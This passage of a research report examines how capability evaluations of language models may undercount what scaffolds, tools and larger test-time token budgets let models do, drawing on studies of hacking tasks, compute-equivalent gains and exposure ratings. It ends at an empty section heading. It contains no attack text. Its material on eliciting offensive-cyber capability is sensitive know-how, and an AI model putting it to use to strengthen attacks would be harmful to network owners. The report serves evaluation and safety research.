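The models people rated in 2023 are obsolete. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that the best models scored 26% higher by mid-2026. That gap of about 33 points is three times the median lag that Gringras and Salahshoor found in academic papers. Researchers and policy analysts still use the 2023 exposure scores in new work.

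Current models can do some tasks on their own that the rubric classed as needing added software. These include summarising documents of more than 2,000 words, which was an example of E2, and reading text from PDFs and scanning images, which were examples of E3. Looking up recent facts on the internet, another example of E2, still needs a tool, but most chatbots now come with one.

Mouchel and colleagues tried to update the labels. They gave seven open-weight models news and research passages about current AI, had them rate the O\*NET tasks again, and weighted their answers to fit observed Claude use. Their "standalone" system is more than a bare model, because it can browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the user's account. The table shows the new labels for the tasks under each 2023 label.

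| 2023 label | Now E1 | Now E2 or E3 | Now E0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (2,526 tasks) | 35.3% | 43.5% | 21.2% |
| E2 (7,641 tasks) | 18.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% |

The standalone system can now handle nearly a fifth of the tasks that once needed added software, including preparing legal briefs, reading the documents in a court case and analysing how people use a website. About two-fifths still need added software. The remaining two-fifths moved to E0, among them inspecting a building site, presenting a case to a jury and negotiating a pay agreement. The 2023 raters had imagined software for these tasks that the newer raters did not find plausible.

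The top row shows why all of these percentages should be read with caution. Language models did not get worse between 2023 and 2026, yet nearly two-thirds of the tasks that a model could once supposedly speed up alone have lost that label. The change must come from the raters and their instructions, which were to judge a task by the part that takes the most time. Since the method moved so many tasks down, the share that moved up could easily have been much larger than 18% under the old standard. Without the extra evidence and instructions, the same seven models gave an average score of 0.47 instead of 0.31, with half credit for software and before any fitting to Claude use. All seven are fairly small models rating what much larger ones can do, and no human experts checked the final labels. Newer systems do alone some of what once needed added software, but nobody has a good estimate of how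 much.

### Are language models a general-purpose technology?

Eloundou and colleagues concluded that language models show the traits of a general-purpose technology: they improve over time, they are pervasive, and they lead to complementary inventions. Their improvement is no longer in doubt, and the evidence that they are pervasive is also good. The 2023 ratings put about 80% of American workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, counting tasks that need added software at half weight. That was a forecast, but actual use has since spread widely. In Anthropic's data, 70% of workers were in jobs with at least some recorded coverage, while the rest, such as cooks and lifeguards, were in jobs with none. The true share with some coverage is probably higher than 70%, since the data cover only one company's models.

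The evidence is weaker for innovational complementarity, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's condition that a better core technology raises the return on downstream invention. People have built a lot of software on language models, and the raters expected it to help with many more tasks. But testing the condition requires results for a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without added software. The 2023 study rated one level of model with and without software, so it can show that software adds something but not that it adds more as the model improves.

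Added software makes less difference to exposure in the 2026 ratings, which assess a more capable model, than in the 2023 ratings, but at least part of this change comes from how exposure was rated. Weighted by employment, the 2023 labels give 15% exposure for the model alone and 56% with software, a gap of 41 points. The new labels, before they are fitted to Claude use, give 23% and 39%, a gap of 16 or 17 points. Taken literally, the smaller gap would suggest that software matters less as models improve. But the new standalone system already includes a browser and office software, so some of the software's contribution is counted as the model's. Exposure with software also fell by 17 points, which must be due to stricter rating, because people can still write the software they could write in 2023.

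A yes-or-no label also misses part of what software adds to a strong model. Suppose a task takes ten hours by hand. A weak model alone cuts that to eight hours, and adding software cuts it to four, so the task is labeled E2. A stronger model alone cuts the time to four hours, and adding software cuts it to one. The task is now labeled E1, which leaves out the software's contribution, even though the software now cuts the remaining time by three-quarters instead of half. As models improve, more tasks reach the threshold without software, so the gap between α and ζ can shrink even while good software becomes more useful. Testing for complementarity therefore requires measuring performance on the same tasks, with the same tools, across several generations of models.

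## What the economic theory predicts about evaluations

The economic theory is about payoffs, but evaluations measure performance, so the argument needs premise 2 to connect them. Without that connection, showing that language models are a general-purpose technology does not show that tests of bare models understate what the models can do.

### Value, capability and harm

The claim that a technology "depends on" its complements may refer to its economic value, its capability, or the harm it can cause. The complementarity condition in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg applies to economic value, specifically a sector's payoff, which can rise because of lower costs or new customers as well as better performance. The technical quality of the core technology, z, is a separate variable. For example, an engineer can measure a chip's clock speed before anyone puts the chip in a product.

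Electric motors show that a technology's value can rise greatly while its technical power stays the same. An engineer could measure an early motor's horsepower on a test bench. Decades later, factory redesigns made motors profitable without adding to that horsepower, so the bench measurement had not been an underestimate. If evaluations of language models are like bench tests, later inventions could multiply the models' value without making any test result wrong.

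But mill owners wanted cloth, and a mill's output also depended on its layout, which no test bench measured. AI evaluations fall somewhere between measuring horsepower and measuring output. A set of virology questions is close to a horsepower rating. A task that requires a model to break into a network is closer to a measure of output, because the tools around the model help produce the result. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's economic model, T, the level of a sector's own technology, can include what those tools contribute. But the theory predicts only how much users will invest in T, not how a test score depends on z and T together.

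Harm can change while capability stays the same. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model with its filter cannot produce such outputs, but the model itself keeps the ability, which the filter only masks. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model might be unable to create malware, yet inexperienced programmers might be able to do so by using it.

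### Complements or substitutes

Suppose that a weaker and a stronger model take the same test, each with and without the same scaffold. If model and scaffold are complements in the strict sense, the scaffold adds more to the stronger model. If they are substitutes, it adds less. These scores are invented:

| | Complements: bare | Complements: with scaffold | Substitutes: bare | Substitutes: with scaffold |
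|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger model | 40 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

The scaffold's gain grows from 10 points to 30 with complements and shrinks from 30 to 10 with substitutes. This change, +20 or −20, plays the same role for scores as the cross-partial derivative does for payoffs.

The bare score is too low in every case, so an undercount does not require strict complementarity. It occurs whenever the scaffold helps, users have it and the test leaves it out. Complementarity affects how the error changes as models improve.

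This affects anyone who corrects bare scores by adding a fixed number of points. In the complements case, the scaffold adds 10 points to the weaker model's score. An evaluator who assumes the same gain for the stronger model will estimate its score at 50, when users can reach 70. In the substitutes case, adding the weaker model's gain to the stronger model's score gives 90, which is 20 too high. The trend also determines which model a bare test misclassifies. With a threshold of 50, the test wrongly clears the stronger model in the complements case but classifies both models correctly in the substitutes case. With a threshold of 30, it wrongly clears the weaker model in the substitutes case but classifies both correctly in the complements case.

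There are good reasons to expect either trend. Scaffolds often make up for a model's weakness, which training may later remove. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes harnesses as containing assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, which go out of date as Claude improves. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it neared what it took to be the limit of its context, the text it can consider at once, so the harness kept starting fresh agents with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this habit, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6 the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the model still worked coherently for over two hours.

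However, a model must be capable enough to use its scaffold. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper on improving models and scaffolds together, calls this limit a "scaffolding ceiling". Once a small model has the right tools and information, further changes to the scaffold can't supply reasoning that the model lacks. A better model raises the ceiling, so the same tools become more useful. The paper also describes the reverse problem, in which a model gains abilities in training that its scaffold gives it no chance to use.

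"Substitute" can also mean, more loosely, that more of one thing makes up for less of another. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal AI agent, argues that looking facts up can substitute for knowing them, and that splitting up a task can substitute for long reasoning. The agent's designers bet that for most personal productivity work a mid-range model in a good harness can match a frontier model without one, though they have not tested this rigorously. They could be right even if models and scaffolds are strict complements. If output is z × T, doubling T makes up for halving z, yet an increase in either still raises the return on the other.

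When a weaker model with tools beats a stronger one without them, we can't tell whether the tools are complements or substitutes in the strict sense. To find out, we have to compare how much each model gains from the tools. On the chart-reading benchmark Chartography, tools added 53 points for Claude Opus 5 and 44 for the stronger Fable 5.1, so they acted as substitutes there.

The invented scores also hold the scaffold fixed, whereas in the economic theory users invent again each time the core technology improves. Anthropic's engineer kept one part of the harness, a separate agent that tried out the finished program and reported faults. With Opus 4.6, this agent was unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program the model had built, the agent found that the record button did not record and that users could not drag clips along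 the timeline. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harness designs shifts rather than shrinks as models improve. Each particular scaffold may then lose its value while the best scaffold for each new model adds as much as before. This is one engineer's judgement from a few builds, so it illustrates the possibility but does not establish a trend.

Controlled experiments have found both trends. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as models improved, scaffolds helped less with software repairs but more with open-ended programming. Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on scaffolds but found the opposite on harder questions.

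### Points and odds

Whether a gain has grown can also depend on the unit. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4. Researchers often work with the logarithm of the odds. Gundlach and colleagues do so because a rise from 94% to 95% often represents more improvement than a one-point rise near the middle of the scale. Here are two more invented pairs of models:

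| | Bare | With scaffold | Points gained | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, weaker | 50% | 70% | 20 | 2.33 |
| Pair A, stronger | 90% | 97% | 7 | 3.59 |
| Pair B, weaker | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.21 |
| Pair B, stronger | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.25 |

In pair A, the scaffold looks like a substitute when measured in percentage points and a complement when measured in odds. In pair B, it is the other way round. The statistics blog Data Colada warns that two factors can reinforce each other in a model of log-odds and still weaken each other's effect on the probability.

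The better unit depends on how success leads to harm. If each success does about the same damage, percentage points are the natural choice, because 20 more successes per hundred attempts do more damage than 7 more. Percentage points can mislead when an attack has many steps and every step must work. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% raises the chance of completing the attack from 12% to 54%, while raising it from 50% to 70% leaves that chance below 0.1%.

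### Four hard cases

The term "complement" is so broad that almost any failure can be attributed to a missing one. For each failure, it helps to ask whether the test left out something that users would have, and whether the evaluator could easily have supplied it.

Suppose a model has to solve engineering problems that end in a long calculation. It sets up a share s of the problems correctly, and without a calculator it gets the arithmetic right in a share a of those. Its bare score is s × a. A calculator raises the score to s, a gain of s(1 − a). A better model sets up more problems correctly, which increases the gain, but it also makes fewer arithmetic errors, which reduces it.

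The same calculator can therefore be a complement or a substitute. The scores match the complements case above if s rises from 20% to 70% and a only from 50% to 57%, and the substitutes case if s rises from 40% to 70% and a from 25% to 86%. Either way, the evaluator should have provided the calculator, since every user has one and it costs almost nothing.

Harding and Sharadin would count the calculator as one of the background conditions of the test. They say a model has an ability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. This definition is generous, since the conditions could include software that performs most of the task. They suggest treating the model and its scaffold together as a new model when the scaffold becomes especially complex.

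Some models, given a command line, could write their own scaffold of search tools, notes and checks. For these models, a bare test leaves out only the command line and the time to use it. The evaluator can supply both, although long runs cost money. Because the model writes the scaffold itself, the scaffold should count towards its capability.

Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models will build the tools they need as they work, but think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important. If models did build their own tools, scaffolds made by others would add less and less, which would make scaffolds look like substitutes for model capability. They would look like complements if one instead compared a bare model with the same model given a command line, because that gap could keep growing.

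*Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a limited form of this, in which a model reviews and edits each of its steps before carrying it out. The two stronger models scored 1 and 4 points higher with this method than with a scaffold optimised by automated search, while the two weaker ones scored 1 and 12 points lower. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good.

Some tasks are impossible offline. A model that can't contact a company's server can't find out what software the server is running today, however well it reasons. Every bare model would score zero on this task, so a series of tests would show no progress until someone connected a model to the server. Connecting one is easy, but an evaluator may not want to give it access to real targets, and a realistic copy of a network takes work to build.

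Access may not be enough either. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave a small model questions that required two searches of a text collection. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 runs the model never reached the entry on the producer, George Litto. A revised harness instead searched for the name found in the first step. The model then reached the entry in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. After the 128 failures, an evaluator might reasonably have concluded that the model could not answer the question, and more runs with the same harness would probably not have helped.

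Someone with perfect written instructions for making a pathogen may still fail for lack of practical laboratory skill. A written test leaves out this complement, but that doesn't make it underestimate what an amateur could do, because the amateur lacks the skill too. The test may well overestimate the amateur. Adding the complement would be expensive, since it would take trials with people in real laboratories. Trials with trained biologists would show what a well-funded team could do and exaggerate the amateur's chances.

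### The best case for the inference, and the best objection

Calculators, command lines and search tools already exist, so evaluators can give a model these tools and measure the difference without economic theory. The theory is useful mainly for complements that nobody has invented by the time of the test.

The best argument about these later inventions is that as models improve, building things around them becomes more profitable, so people build more. Some of what they build will make systems more capable, not just cheaper or more convenient. Software is easy to copy, so criminals can use tools written for programmers or law firms. Evaluators can't list these tools in advance. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that outsiders often can't easily assess a sector's technology, let alone anticipate it, and that few people would once have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a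 computing task. The gap between a model's score at release and what users can do with it would then grow the longer the model stays in use. This would happen even if no single scaffold added more to stronger models, as long as people kept inventing new scaffolds.

The best objection is that an incentive to invent does not determine what people invent. The payoffs in the theory come from legitimate business, and much of what businesses want, such as a link to an insurer's claims database, is useless to an attacker. Developers also respond to these incentives. When a scaffold proves useful, they can train the next model to do the same thing unaided, or train a model inside its scaffold, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest Anthropic could do with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code. The next evaluation would then include the improvement, so an undercount would last only until the developer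 tests the next model, perhaps a few months.

The objection is right that the theory gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on a dangerous-capability score, but it is less convincing about timing. A test of the next model may come soon enough if the developer can still withdraw the old one or strengthen its safeguards, but such a test does not help with an old model whose weights are already public. To find out how dangerous such a model has become, evaluators would have to test it again with the software that people have since built for it.

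## Two measures of the gap: equivalent training compute and test-time budgets

Ten extra points on a chemistry exam are hard to compare with ten extra points on a hacking test, so measuring how much evaluations leave out requires a common unit. Researchers have tried two. The older is the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, and the newer is the amount of compute a model may use while working on a task.

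### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training at small cost. They sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser that the model learns to use
- prompting, such as showing the model solved examples or asking it to reason step by step
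- scaffolding, such as programs that pass information between copies of the model
- solution choice, in which the model produces many answers and some method picks one
- data, meaning better material for a short round of further training, or fine-tuning

To compare these, they used the compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
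2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p\*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model would reach p\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute. Both amounts of compute should be the minimum needed to reach that performance, since otherwise the ratio partly reflects wasteful training.

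Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for small models that beat larger ones with the help of an enhancement. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain is at least about 20-fold.

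| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | above 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT, a model with a web browser (tools) | above 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (prompting) | above 9 | none | 10 |
| LATS agent (scaffolding) | above 10 | none | 80 |
| Second model picks the best of 100 answers (solution choice) | above 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
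| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers (data) | about 5 in science, above 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

The LATS agent shows why running costs are high. It explores possible solutions as a tree up to eight steps deep, considers five options at each step, and calls the model twice for each option, for a total of up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, even though GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train.

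Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, while fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written to inform governments, summarized this as an improvement equivalent to about five times the pretraining compute, for under 1% of that compute. The gains vary a lot, however. Toolformer gained nothing at translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

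### One estimate worked through

Sometimes no larger model matched the enhanced one closely enough, so Davidson and colleagues had to assume a relationship between compute and scores. One case involved a verifier, a model that rates other models' answers. Its developers had people check every step of each training solution, whereas an earlier method checked only the final answer. This raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored about 20 points higher under the earlier method.

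Suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. An 8-point improvement is then 8/20 of the way to a 200-fold increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The result depends as much on the 20 points added by extra compute as on the 8 added by the enhancement. If 200 times more compute had added only 10 points, the same enhancement would have had a compute-equivalent gain of 69. If it had added 40, the gain would have been about 3. A large gain may therefore mean that the enhancement is very good, or only that extra training does little for that benchmark. A fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on science papers combined with a majority vote among the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues described some of these fitted values as implausibly high.

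### Why the survey's numbers are probably too high

Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. They are also more likely to compare it with a larger model when the result makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues then generally kept the highest gain they could calculate for each benchmark. They acknowledge the first two biases and trust the overall pattern more than any single estimate.

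Two of Davidson and colleagues' 13 estimates, including Toolformer's, compare models from different families, which differ in design and training data as well as in size. Others rely on inefficiently trained models. The figure of 9 for step-by-step reasoning, for example, comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another family of models, seven of eight benchmarks gave gains between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

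A more basic problem with agents is that C′ does not exist for tasks a bare model cannot attempt at all, such as scanning a company's server. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several scaffolds, either for this reason or because they lacked data. The measure therefore cannot be used where leaving out the tools makes the largest difference.

Much of what the survey counted as an enhancement is also now part of the released model. One of its highest figures, above 3,900, is for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, scored by how often people preferred the answers. Developers now do this before release, so a test of a bare model already includes it. METR (2024) measured the effects of the developer's fine-tuning and of later enhancements separately on 195 tasks, such as setting up a web server. The base version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of them, and OpenAI's fine-tuned version of June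 2023 at 30%. METR's work on tools, prompts and choosing between actions then raised the rate to 38%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. METR still expected better methods to produce further gains. On these tasks, though, most of the improvement over the base model came from fine-tuning that any test of the released model would include.

### Later estimates

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10.

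Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models made these gains with less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. In a separate article, it judged that using the same compute for more pretraining of GPT-4o would have improved that model negligibly. For the Claude models, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from longer thinking during the test. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model descended from, so it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

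Reasoning is now built into leading models, as instruction-following was before it. This supports the objection that developers absorb useful additions into later models. It also means that an evaluator who tested GPT-4o in mid-2024 with every tool then available would still have missed a gain of perhaps tenfold that reached the public within months.

Forecasting such gains would require knowing how quickly they accumulate. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the Davidson survey to look for a trend over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, preferably on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI has used this measure in controlled experiments on a small version of GPT-2, but those experiments tested changes to how a model is trained, such as a different network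 design, and did not include tools or scaffolds.

It's also unclear how gains combine. Multiplying Toolformer's gain of 20 by the verifier's 26 would give 520. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true combined gains are much lower than such products, but few of the papers they read had measured enhancements both separately and together.

### Capability as a curve

The second measure is how a model's score changes with test-time compute, the computation it spends while working on a task. This measure doesn't require a comparison with a hypothetical larger model. Evaluators usually limit test-time compute by setting a budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and stop the run when the budget is used up. Instead of reporting the score at one budget, they can plot scores across several. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only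 a lower bound.

According to a note by METR (2026), a model's raw score is good enough if it hardly changes with spending, provided the budget was reasonable. If extra spending still raises the score a lot, the measure has to take spending into account.

In the first case METR studied, its GPT-4 agents of 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, so larger budgets mattered little. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular from March 2026, found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. The models solved around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so steady progress required exponentially more tokens.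 Even so, with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost only about $10, and none cost more than $60.

The most controlled study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI. They gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the same simple scaffold. They ran each model on every task of five benchmarks, five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

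The study's agents could run for millions of tokens because of two simple aids. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to consider at once, the model replaced the older parts with a summary (compaction). It could also submit a new answer after a failed one. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual published range to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain in points |
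|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, gives a much larger figure, a rise of about 25% in performance on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The figures differ because they start from different token budgets. The more generous published tests of TerminalBench already allow over 7 million tokens, so they capture most of that rise, but a test that stopped at 1 million would miss it. The size of the undercount for software therefore depends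 mainly on which test one looks at.

The two large gains in the table also need care. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not identify which one. The gain was 15.5 points for models that received feedback and 8.3 for those that did not. For most of the benchmarks, scoring only the first or the last answer gave lower results. The 15.5-point figure is therefore a fair estimate for someone who can recognise a correct answer, but too high for anyone else. Still, the models had no tools on this exam, so even a bare model can score well below its ability when it has too little time to think.

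### Why long tasks fail first

AISI found that the budget matters most for long tasks. It took 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and, for each, looked up the fewest tokens with which any model had succeeded. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly as

tokens = k × (hours)^b

where k is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1. With b = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With b = 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

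Suppose that b is 1 and that a one-hour task needs a million tokens. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is ample for a one-hour task, barely enough for a 2.5-hour task, and far too small for a ten-hour task, however skilled the model is. The resulting failures look just like a lack of ability. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

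Token budgets strongly affect time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. For the strongest models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

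The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month figures come from different sets of models.

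The 14-hour figure is probably the least certain of these. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only six tasks in the set took eight hours or more as of May 2026, and the longest took 12, so a 14-hour horizon would be longer than any task the models attempted. AISI knew that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what models could do, but kept it on purpose. The low limit made results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

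Running out of tokens can't fully explain failures on long tasks either. The higher budget was 20 times the lower one. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the formula implies that models could have managed tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success in four runs out of five. Still, it suggests that models with plenty of tokens fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as losing track of the plan or lacking a skill.

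Newer models can also need fewer tokens, so a fixed limit constrains them less. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, counting only the tasks a model could solve. But most of the progress between generations came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. A limit that is high enough for today's test set may therefore be too low for the next, harder one.

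### Where more compute adds little

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens, more than 600 times as much, added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. A model can run an exploit it has written to see whether it works, but it has no similar way to test its medical advice. McFadyen and colleagues add that their scaffold or the automatic grading may have hidden some improvement.

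Many dangerous tasks are probably more like HealthBench than like hacking in this respect. A model planning how to grow a pathogen can't determine from its own text whether the culture would survive. The large gains on hacking tasks are therefore weak evidence about gains on biology tasks, even for the same model with the same budget.

Results from other fields are similarly uneven. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.0 point lower on average at a higher reasoning effort, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining three runs by a vote used three times as many tokens and added half a point. Choosing the best of the three using the answer key added 4.5 points, so the runs contained better answers, but the model had no reliable way to identify them.

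More tokens may also fail to correct a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that trained another model to improve it. On a benchmark of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and roughly 11 million further tokens added 2.1 points. On harder benchmarks, the agents used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, even when the task required a different one.

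Other caps hide nearly all of a model's capability. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) had a model build circuit simulations with an output budget of 115,000 tokens, and the model passed 1 run out of 48. In the failed runs, it spent the whole budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 runs out of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight. AISI and Irregular also found that a larger budget can lower the cost per success, counting the cost of all attempts. This cost fell at first, as more runs had time to finish, and then rose once the extra tokens went mostly to runs that could no longer succeed.

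### A complement or only more spending?

A larger test-time budget often helps, but test-time compute is a complement to model quality in the strict sense only if the same increase helps a better model more. The evidence on this is mixed and depends on how the model uses the budget.

Test-time compute looks like a complement to model capability when it is spent on one long run, at least on some kinds of task. On AISI's hacking tasks, larger budgets widened the lead of newer models over older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly continued. Compute looks like a substitute when it is spread across many short attempts in parallel. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget into ten attempts and counted a success if any of them worked, newer models benefited less than older ones on all five benchmarks. Several of the newest did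 slightly better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten attempts. With only six models, these patterns are suggestive at best.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also found that gains differed by task. Models with more training gained more per token on hard, long tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. The largest useful budget grew over time, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

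The same study gives a rough conversion rate between the two measures in this section. Reducing training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, or a factor of 25. At that rate, the 20-fold increase in AISI's token budget is equivalent to about 8.5 times as much training compute. The LATS agent in the older survey used 80 times the compute per answer, which by itself would be equivalent to a gain of about 23. Its measured gain was "above 10", so the agent's design may have contributed nothing beyond a way to use more compute. Extra test-time compute can't explain Toolformer's gain, because its answers took no more compute than before. The conversion rate is an average from different models and tasks, so these estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude.

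The essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that "only more spending" can mean paying for a larger task or making up for limited ability. A person who works for ten hours costs ten times as much as one who works for an hour, but the extra money doesn't make the person more able. Up to some length of task, a model's costs probably grow in the same proportion. A low token limit then stops the model before it can finish, so the test result is weak evidence of its ability. Beyond that length, each further improvement costs disproportionately more, and the spending does make up for limited ability.

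Tokens also differ from the complements in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, which are inventions. A factory's new layout had to be designed, whereas anyone with a credit card can buy tokens. But users need some invention before they can use so many. Without compaction or something like it, a model that can consider 200,000 tokens at once has no good way to work through 50 million. Compute can also replace part of a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce a scaffolded system's results without the scaffold. Models of the same size fell short, but larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap.

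This part of the undercount should be easier to fix than the part due to future inventions, since an evaluator can buy the same tokens today that an attacker can. But token prices keep falling, so a run that only a government would pay for this year may later be affordable for an amateur. Some recent models also keep improving with more compute per task than they ever used in training, which *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) calls "compute extrapolation". For these models, the developer's training records don't show where the improvement stops.

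The evaluator also has to pay for attempts at many tasks, while someone who wants to break into one network pays only for attempts on that network. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,500 per model. If each run had ten times the token budget and cost ten times as much, the total would be about $35,000.

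## How much the scaffold changes a model's score

A bigger token budget lets a model work for longer, but the scaffold determines what it can do in that time. Researchers measure a scaffold's effect by giving one model the same tasks with different software around it. The usual baseline is a simple loop, often called ReAct, in which the model takes an action, such as running a command, looks at the result and chooses its next action. More elaborate scaffolds add planning, checking or several copies of the model. Most of these studies compare scaffolds with each other and don't test a bare model, so they provide limited evidence about tests without tools.

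### Three scaffolds on the same questions

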